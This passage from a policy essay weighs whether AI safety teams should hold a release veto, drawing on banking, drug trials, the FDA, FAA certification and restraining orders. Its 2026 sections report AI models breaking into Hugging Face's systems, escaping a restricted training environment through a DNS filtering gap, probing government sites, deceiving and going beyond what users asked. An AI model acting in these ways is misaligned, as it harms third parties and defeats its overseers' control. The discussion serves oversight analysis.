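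*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) gives a reason to take the cautious-board explanation seriously. Banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 crisis, after Russia defaulted on its debt, also tended to do badly in 2007 and 2008. Some trait of these banks lasted for a decade, and it may have shaped both their lending and their choice of risk officer.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board with banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. The first group lost less for their shareholders during the crisis and had a better return on equity. The usual marks of good governance, such as a high share of independent directors, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. One explanation is that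 independent directors are of little use if they hear about risk only through the chief executive.

This supports critics of a veto, because the better banks seem to have managed with a direct line to the board, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. But the same doubts about cause and effect apply, and both studies mostly measured losses to the banks and their owners. Directors have more reason to listen to warnings about those losses than to warnings about harm to strangers.

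### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, then one of Britain's largest banks. By his own account, he warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. Moore said a sales manager who had never run a risk department then took over his work.

HBOS asked its own auditor, KPMG, to look into Moore's allegations, and KPMG sided with the bank. Moore settled a claim for unfair dismissal and agreed to keep quiet. Four years after he left, HBOS nearly collapsed, and Lloyds TSB took it over with the help of public money.

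Moore made his allegations public in February 2009, in evidence to a parliamentary committee. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the regulator that supervised British banks, resigned from that post within a day but denied the allegations.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in *An Accident Waiting to Happen* (2013) that successive heads of risk at HBOS lacked experience in the field, had less power than the divisions they were supposed to check, and knew that their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank. It called these weaknesses "a matter of design, not accident".

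That is good evidence that a bank can keep a risk department and give it little attention, but weaker evidence that listening to Moore would have saved HBOS. His job was to make sure the bank followed the rules, and much of his concern was about how it sold products to the public. The bank's largest losses, about £25 billion, came from lending to companies, which a veto over sales practices would not have stopped. Such a veto might not have stopped the sales practices either, since Crosby could dismiss whoever held it.

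The people in charge did face consequences, but only years later. Britain's regulator fined the head of corporate lending £500,000 in 2012, and Crosby gave up his knighthood and 30% of his pension in 2013. Consequences eight or nine years away were unlikely to deter an executive deciding in 2004 whether to heed a risk manager.

### Committees that watch clinical trials

In many large clinical trials, neither the patients nor the sponsor, usually a drug company or a government agency, knows who is getting the new drug. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, does know. It reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming people, is clearly working or has no realistic chance of working. FDA guidance from 2006 describes the committee's role as advising the sponsor, which then decides.

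Pfizer had spent around $800 million developing torcetrapib, a drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol, and was testing it in about 15,000 people. On 30 November 2006 its chief executive praised the drug to investors. Two days later the trial's monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so that day and dropped the drug. Its shares fell by more than a tenth when the market opened.

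Few AI launches would cost a company that much to cancel, so this is a very hard test of non-binding advice. But nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how often sponsors comply. Companies seldom disclose a committee's recommendations while a trial continues, so a sponsor that ignored one might escape notice. The well-documented cases suggest that sponsors nearly always stop the trial when a committee tells them that patients are dying.

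When sponsors depart from the committee's advice, they often stop the trial sooner. In 2004 the monitoring board for an American trial of oestrogen in 10,739 women could not agree on what to do about an increase in strokes. The trial's sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, stopped it anyway, about a year early. Sponsors also stop trials for worse reasons. The company behind CONVINCE, a trial of a blood-pressure drug in more than 16,000 people, ended it two years early to save money, without waiting for results that would justify stopping.

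Sponsors comply partly because they do not know enough to argue. To reject a recommendation, Pfizer would have had to look at which patients were taking the drug. Doing that in the middle of a trial may ruin it, because regulators can no longer be sure that the company didn't adjust the trial to suit the results. An AI company's chief executive, by contrast, can read the same test results as the safety team and hear a more favorable interpretation of them from the product team.

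Ignoring the committee would also weaken the company's position in court. If a patient died after the company had rejected a recommendation to stop the trial, the family's lawyers could show that independent experts had warned the company.

The FDA can also halt a trial with an order called a clinical hold, and the ethics boards that approved it can suspend their approval. A company that continued a trial after hearing that its drug was killing people would probably have to stop within days. The committee's advice is therefore non-binding mainly in a formal sense, and its success is better evidence for advice backed by an outside veto than for advice alone.

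A committee can also take its objections outside the company. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and to the government institute that helped run the trial, objecting that the figure came from outdated data. The institute made the complaint public within a day, and AstraZeneca published a slightly lower figure of 76% on 25 March, after the complaint had become public.

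### The FDA's advisory committees

The FDA itself takes advice that it may reject. For difficult decisions, it convenes a committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public and then vote, but the FDA's staff make the decision.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compares advisory committees' votes on drugs from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's decisions. The agency departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter, for example by refusing a drug that the committee had supported. It was more permissive than its advisers in only about 1 case in 18.

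But most votes favour approval, and a committee that votes yes gives the FDA no chance to be more permissive. The relevant figure for release decisions is how often the FDA approves a drug that a committee opposed. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported but turned down only 67% of those they opposed, so about a third of the negative votes did not keep a drug off the market. Some of those drugs probably won approval later, after the company had supplied more data, which is a reasonable result of an adviser's objection.

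Timing may explain part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its committees. If the FDA declines to approve a drug that its committee liked, then approves it two years later, it was stricter than the committee at first but agreed with it in the end.

If an AI company followed its safety team's objections as often as the FDA follows its advisers' negative votes, the objections would stop two releases in three. The company would probably follow them less often than that, because FDA officials do not earn more when they approve a drug. The FDA's advisers' votes are also public, while OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its advisory group's recommendations.

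### Aducanumab

The best-known override of an FDA committee concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Later that year it announced that, with more data, one of them had succeeded, though the other had still failed. In the successful trial, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale.

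In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through a different route, accelerated approval, on the grounds that the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked its advisory committee about that route. Three committee members resigned, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called the approval probably the worst in recent American history.

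Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Several large hospitals refused to give it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans with Alzheimer's, decided to pay for it only for patients in approved trials. Biogen sold about $3 million worth of the drug in 2021 and gave up on it in 2024. A congressional investigation concluded that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities".

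The FDA ignored its advisers, but Biogen's drug still failed commercially. The public vote gave hospitals and Medicare a respectable reason to refuse it. The FDA's reasoning about plaques now looks somewhat better than it did, which weakens the committee's case a little. Lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial reported in 2022, although many neurologists doubt that patients notice so small an effect.

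An AI company that rejected its safety team's advice would not need to persuade an insurer. Customers can start using a model within minutes of its launch. The safety team's disapproval will not deter a criminal who wants to misuse the model, though it might deter large business customers if they knew about it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on releases, and the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. Yet the company held back its own work several times in 2026.

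After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI writes that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

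On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its published Preparedness Framework had also committed it to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Executives who carried on would have broken a written promise while the government was watching, so the August pause is a better test of whether a company keeps its commitments than of whether it follows advice.

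OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. That is hard to reconcile with the company's own account, in which it lists the break-in at Hugging Face as one of two developments behind the slowdown and says one pause followed it immediately. Executives are unusually ready to listen to safety staff just after a model has broken into another company's systems.

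Before the break-in, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If safety staff asked for monitoring and executives refused, then non-binding advice failed. If the staff also underestimated the model, a veto would have worked no better than advice. OpenAI has published nothing that shows which of these happened.

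OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after finding that Astra might be Critical.

On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the escape to a second pause in training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. Siddiqui reports that earlier in September former researchers had issued widely shared warnings and some employees had resigned. Training resumed on 1 October.

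OpenAI did not say in its August account who recommended or approved the first pause, and nobody appears to have identified who recommended or approved the second. Staff are expected to halt a run themselves if they can't clear a serious alarm, so they may have started some of the stoppages without asking anyone. But a two-week pause across OpenAI's most advanced models almost certainly needed approval from top executives.

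### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing to a direct test because it concerned a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but on 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the launch would not go ahead.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI acted on concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

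Researchers objected, and the company listened. It is not public whether the Safety Advisory Group or Jain's team made a formal recommendation, or whether Sam Altman decided personally. Jain explained the decision to the press, but she may not have made it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, despite its testers' unease. This time it put its researchers' concerns ahead of releasing a more capable product, which is encouraging. But the advice was unusually easy to follow. OpenAI had paused training only the week before. Its president was due at a White House meeting of AI executives the next day, at a time when companies were under pressure to answer for misuse of their models, and Altman was about to speak at the company's annual developer conference. OpenAI also already had a strong new model to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier. Holding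 back the next version would have been much harder if a rival had been ahead and OpenAI had had nothing else to offer.

Outsiders also see only the advice that OpenAI both followed and disclosed, whether by choice or because it was forced to. If safety staff objected to ten releases in 2026 and executives held back one, the public record would look the same as if staff had objected only to that one. Researchers can count the votes that the FDA rejected, but for OpenAI they know of one success and not the total number of objections, so they can't calculate how often the company follows its safety staff's advice.

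The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, in which several experts welcomed the decision with similar reservations. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it great news but wanted a way to find out how such decisions are made, and independent oversight of them. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's in London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but pointed out that the company had not released enough information to show how likely it was to cause harm. The decision may therefore have been a false alarm, which would count against critics' expectation that advisers raise fewer of them.

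OpenAI does not seem to have concluded that advice is enough. On the day it confirmed the decision, it published its guidelines on safety cases for training. 卜 describes their main provisions in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Before a frontier training run starts or continues, senior leaders review the argument that it is safe. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the safety lead and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. Before the review, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Responsibility for safety also counts in performance reviews.

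These vetoes apply to training, not releases. Most of the people who hold them are research executives, and the article does not say whether the chief executive can overrule them. OpenAI was also still putting the guidelines into practice. Still, although executives had listened to safety concerns that summer, the company decided that a safety lead should be able to do more than make recommendations.

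### What makes advice hard to ignore

Advice has more influence when people outside the organisation can read it. An AI company could publish its safety team's recommendation with each major release, much as the FDA's committees vote in public, and leave out details that would help an attacker. But advisers who know that the press will read their recommendation may tone down their doubts, and executives may pressure them to do so. Waiting three months to publish would reduce that pressure, but customers would then get the information too late for it to influence their decision to use the model.

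Advisers also need to report to someone who can't easily be embarrassed by their findings. After the financial crisis, the Walker Review (2009), a British government review of how banks were run, recommended that a bank should need its board's agreement to remove the chief risk officer. Since 2014, American rules have required the largest banks to have their chief risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. An AI company could easily copy either rule. The first would have made it harder for HBOS to get rid of Moore quietly, though it would not have helped if the board had agreed with Crosby.

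Liability can make executives listen, but only if the company expects to pay for enough of the damage. In the earlier example of a launch worth $500 million with a 1 in 100 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the company loses by launching only if it expects to pay more than half the damage. A written warning from the safety team would make it easier for victims to win in court, and so raise the share the company expects to pay.

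Directors can also be liable for having no way to hear safety warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's business is also incorporated in Delaware, so its directors have some reason to make sure that safety warnings reach them. But people who fear a lawsuit may raise their doubts in conversation rather than in writing. A company that wants useful advice therefore has to make written recommendations compulsory, so that a missing one looks worse in court than a critical one.

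The person who ignores advice also has to face the consequences, and soon enough to matter. Pfizer would have faced regulators and grieving families within weeks, while Crosby lost part of his pension nine years after dismissing Moore. At an AI company, the board could tie a chief executive's bonus to whether an overruled warning proves correct within, say, two years. This would do little to deter an executive from taking a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, because the executive would almost always collect the bonus.

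No AI company has all of this in place. OpenAI followed its researchers' advice in September 2026 while reporters, the White House and its own staff were watching, and much of that attention will fade if a year passes without another escape. If OpenAI began publishing its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, outsiders could at least check whether executives still follow them when fewer people are watching.

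## How outside regulators have performed as gatekeepers

A regulator with the power to block releases could be as overcautious, or as narrow in its view of risk, as the safety teams that critics distrust. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Researchers and official inquiries have examined both agencies' mistakes for decades. For 13 days in the summer of 2026, the federal government also decided who could use a new AI model.

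### Drugs that arrived late or never

Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA rejected it. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market because its manufacturer had not tested it properly. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended this automatic approval and made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

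Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is probably the most famous good decision by any regulator, but it did not keep the drug away from Americans entirely. Seidman writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the law exempted experimental use and that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and women who got it this way gave birth to ten deformed babies. Requiring approval for the public release of AI models would leave a similar gap if companies could still give unapproved models to selected customers or their own staff.

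American companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, reports 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound not sold before) from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated whether the law's benefits outweighed its costs. As Seidman summarises the results, patients saved roughly $100 million a year by not buying ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year. Peltzman was much less sure about safety, but thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get important drugs sooner.

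Peltzman's estimate depends on how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He predicted this number from trends in demand up to 1962 and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. Grabowski and colleagues object that other things changed at the same time. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Advances in toxicology had made thorough testing more expensive, and many companies would have done that testing without the law to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought this fear would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

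The FDA first replied that the number of *important* new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this, since most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline too. They also reexamined a study in which Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of the law from that of running out of discoveries. Baily's figures implied that the law had more than tripled the research spending needed to produce the same number of drugs. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the estimated effect of regulation grew and the evidence that discoveries were running out disappeared. But Baily's measure of regulation only distinguishes the years before 1962 from the years since, so it also includes any effect of the thalidomide scare.

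Fewer new drugs appeared in Britain as well, although British law did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Part of the British decline occurred because American laboratories were sending fewer discoveries abroad. The 1962 law therefore probably explains much of the American decline, but not all of it, and Peltzman's estimate of the cost is likely too high.

### The official who approved no heart drugs

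FDA staff also told Seidman about a single official who could block any new cardiovascular drug. This official distrusted everything drug companies said and believed doctors already had enough drugs. The staff considered both attitudes sound but thought the official took them too far. Between 1968 and 1972, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs.

Critics fear that an AI safety team with a veto would be too cautious, as the FDA has been with drugs. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, thought Congress made such caution more likely. He said his staff had lost count of the hearings criticising the approval of a drug, but could not find one in the FDA's history that investigated a failure to approve one. FDA reviewers might therefore have had even more reason to block a drug than an AI company's safety team has to block a release, because the team's colleagues will complain about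 a needless delay.

The FDA eventually corrected the problem, helped by evidence from abroad. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the FDA's greater caution. The FDA had dismissed Peltzman's economic analysis, but a senior official called Wardell's work "important". From 1970 the agency's managers removed what they saw as bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the FDA had improved markedly. The head of its drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier claim that American patients were missing nothing.

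Wardell could count the drugs that the FDA had wrongly held back because another country had approved them. A similar count may be possible for AI, since a rival often releases a comparable model within months after a release is blocked. But the comparison takes time to become reliable. In 1973, a Senate committee pressed Peltzman to name useful drugs that Americans could not get, and he mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain a few years later.

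### One standard for every disease

The FDA may be too strict about drugs for some diseases and too lax about drugs for others. It normally expects a trial result so good that a useless drug would produce it by luck at most 2.5% of the time. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what that threshold should be for each of 25 major causes of death. They weigh the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

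The first version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), put the best threshold at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it in an advanced form. The best threshold was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It was only 1.2% for prostate cancer, so the usual standard was too lax for that disease. A later version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017) gives a range of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

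A commentary published by the BMJ called the looser threshold for pancreatic cancer a bad idea. It would let through a lot of useless drugs. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 10 work. Under the usual threshold, 8 of those 10 would pass, along with about 2 of the 90 useless ones. If the FDA loosened the threshold to 27.9% and the trials stayed the same, nearly all of the 10 good drugs would pass, along with about 25 useless ones. A dying patient with no other treatment might accept those odds, but doctors would have to choose among about 35 drugs, most of which do nothing, and companies would have less reason to find out which ones work.

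Even so, the calculation is a good argument against a single standard of proof. An AI regulator that demanded the same evidence for every release could easily be too strict about a model with a few trusted users and too lax about one whose weights anyone can download. A safety team with a veto could make the same mistake, but only for its own company's models.

### Approvals just before a deadline

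Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for a promise of faster decisions. By 2008 the agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on new drug reviews that year. A regulator that depends on companies for money and has promised them faster decisions may start to approve too many products.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having such problems if the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind, or if it left the market.

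The FDA said it could not reproduce those numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drugs centre, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had omitted "a whole bunch", and put the raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

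The correction left most of the gap in place, but the gap rests on only about 13 of 88 drugs (15%) in one group and about 11 of 226 (5%) in the other. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be roughly 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A longer study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that approvals pile up before deadlines and linked this to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the errors and accounted for those explanations, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the reply did not come from a neutral party.

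One alternative explanation is that reviewers with doubts about a drug will probably use all the time available, so riskier drugs would collect at the deadline even if nobody rushed. The pile-up seems well established, since Throckmorton described it too, but the claim that deadlines cause dangerous approvals remains unproven. That possibility still matters for AI, because companies release new models every few months and would press for short deadlines.

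### Thirteen days of government approval for GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

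The preview began the next day with about 20 companies. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback. Officials at CAISI, the government's AI testing body, then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer their questions. The model went on general sale on 9 July.

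The government did this without using a legal power to block a release. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing and told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before a wider release, but the scheme did not exist yet. When the restrictions ended, a White House official denied having given OpenAI approval and said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

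That is hard to reconcile with a memo to OpenAI's staff, quoted by The Information, in which Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did, because earlier that month the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI explained its decision more diplomatically, saying that complying was the quickest way to a general release.

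The government does not appear to have published any criteria for choosing customers or lifting the limits. OpenAI had rated the most capable version, Sol, below the Critical level for cybersecurity based on its own tests. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. Officials may have seen something that worried them more, or they may have wanted time to check OpenAI's results. Without published criteria or findings, outsiders can't tell whether the delay was a false alarm.

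The argument for the request is that it gave government testers about two more weeks before any paying customer could use the model, and that the delay did little harm. A 13-day hold is much shorter than the years of delay that drug companies complained about. OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept its best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems, and should not become the "long-term default". Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting, would address this by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first.

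Other critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the delay. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school, who called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. A company that officials dislike would have nowhere to appeal. Sexton gives a reason to take this concern seriously. GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Anthropic's Fable 5, but the government issued an export order only for Fable 5, at a time when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

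The restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken that suspicion somewhat, because they affected OpenAI too. But both episodes support the view that a government can block releases as arbitrarily as any safety team. A safety team at least has to work within a published framework, even if executives can change it.

The government's approval process also covered only customers' access. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July during an internal test, so a list of approved customers could not have prevented it, and only people inside the company could have stopped it.

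### Boeing employees who sign for the government

CAISI's testers needed OpenAI's experts to answer questions, but the FAA depends much more on the companies it regulates. It lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of checking that a design meets its rules. These employees review calculations, watch tests and sign findings on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer pays them. When the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this kind of work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

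The FAA delegates partly to save money. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. It also delegates because the engineers who understand a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. Both reasons apply to AI, because AI companies pay far more than the government can and know things about their models that they have not published.

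On paper, an authorised Boeing employee has something close to a release veto. If that employee decides a part does not meet the rules, an executive without the same authority cannot lawfully approve it instead. This protection comes from federal law, so Boeing cannot remove it by changing company policy.

The 737 MAX showed how little a regulator's power to block a product may achieve in practice. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

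The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a survey that Boeing carried out in 2016, while the aircraft was being certified. Of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when the aircraft's software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

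Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report with help from whistleblowers, and that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". Boeing's own admission supports the report's central complaint, that the company withheld crucial information. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

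The FAA's own officials also failed. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

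The FAA had the legal power to block the aircraft but approved it because its managers trusted Boeing too much. The FDA official made the opposite mistake with heart drugs, keeping good ones off the market by distrusting companies too much. Regulators can be overcautious or captured, so the critics' arguments also count against their own remedy, though less so where a regulator has to publish its reasons and outsiders can compare its decisions with another country's.

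### Protecting the people who refuse

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that kept delegation, although many people wanted to end it. The law gave more protection to the Boeing employees who act for the FAA. The agency now has to approve each of them, and they may talk to it directly. Supervisors who interfere with their work face fines.

The same law set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its certification staff so that they no longer answered to aircraft programme managers. This left fewer opportunities for interference, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate when setting pay or choosing whom to lay off first. It also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

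A Boeing case shows both the value and the limits of the new protection. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against the company for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the agency had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and a colleague from outside the certification unit had pressed that employee to sign anyway so that Boeing could deliver on schedule. The FAA treated the pressure itself as an offence. But Boeing takes in that much money in less than half an hour, so the fine can hardly deter it. Later that month the FAA gave back part of Boeing's power to issue final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had taken that power away after the crashes and after production defects in the 787.

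In aviation, the regulator relies on company employees who can refuse to sign off. If they give in to pressure, the regulator approves an aircraft based on findings it doesn't have the staff to check. An insider veto and outside regulation are therefore partly complements, though critics of a release veto usually present them as alternatives. The law can stop management from dismissing an employee who refuses, which no company policy can guarantee, and that employee can notice problems that a visiting inspector would miss.

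The FDA needs less of this help because its own staff decide whether to approve a drug. It still relies on companies to run the trials and report all the results, and it can do so much of the checking itself because it has a large budget. An AI regulator as poorly funded as CAISI would have to trust someone at OpenAI or Anthropic to say whether the safeguards work, and would have good reason to make sure that person could say no without losing their job.

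## Vetoes that expire or can be overridden

Most objections to giving a safety team a veto over releases depend on the veto being final, which would leave management unable to correct a team that is too cautious, sees only one kind of risk or ignores what competitors are selling. A limited veto still lets the team stop a launch, but the block eventually expires or someone else can lift it.

Courts, the British government, NASA and Google have found ways to stop a risky decision without giving one cautious person the final say. To see how an AI company could copy them, suppose it plans to release a model at noon on Thursday. At noon on Monday, its safety team finds a new way around the safeguards against cyber misuse, which works in 6 of 200 attempts to get help breaking into a hospital's computers. The product team thinks it can tighten the filters after the launch, but the safety team suspects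 a deeper weakness and expects to need two weeks to check.

### A hold that lapses unless renewed

An American federal judge can order someone to stop an activity before hearing that person's side. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, this temporary restraining order expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for a similar period, but only for good cause and with reasons on the record. Anyone who wants a longer ban must win at a fuller hearing, with evidence from both sides. The person who asked for the order usually has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves mistaken.

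At the AI company, the head of safety could sign a seven-day hold on Monday afternoon, which would block Thursday's launch. The hold would list the six successful attempts and the tests needed to resolve the question. It would end the following Monday unless the head of safety showed what the team had learned and persuaded somebody else, such as the director who chairs the board's safety committee, to renew it. If the team could renew the hold by itself, it could keep doing so and would in effect have a permanent veto.

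If the safeguards turn out to be good enough, the company has lost four days. But no hold begins if the team wrongly decides on Monday that six failures in 200 are tolerable, and the company releases the model.

### An override with written reasons

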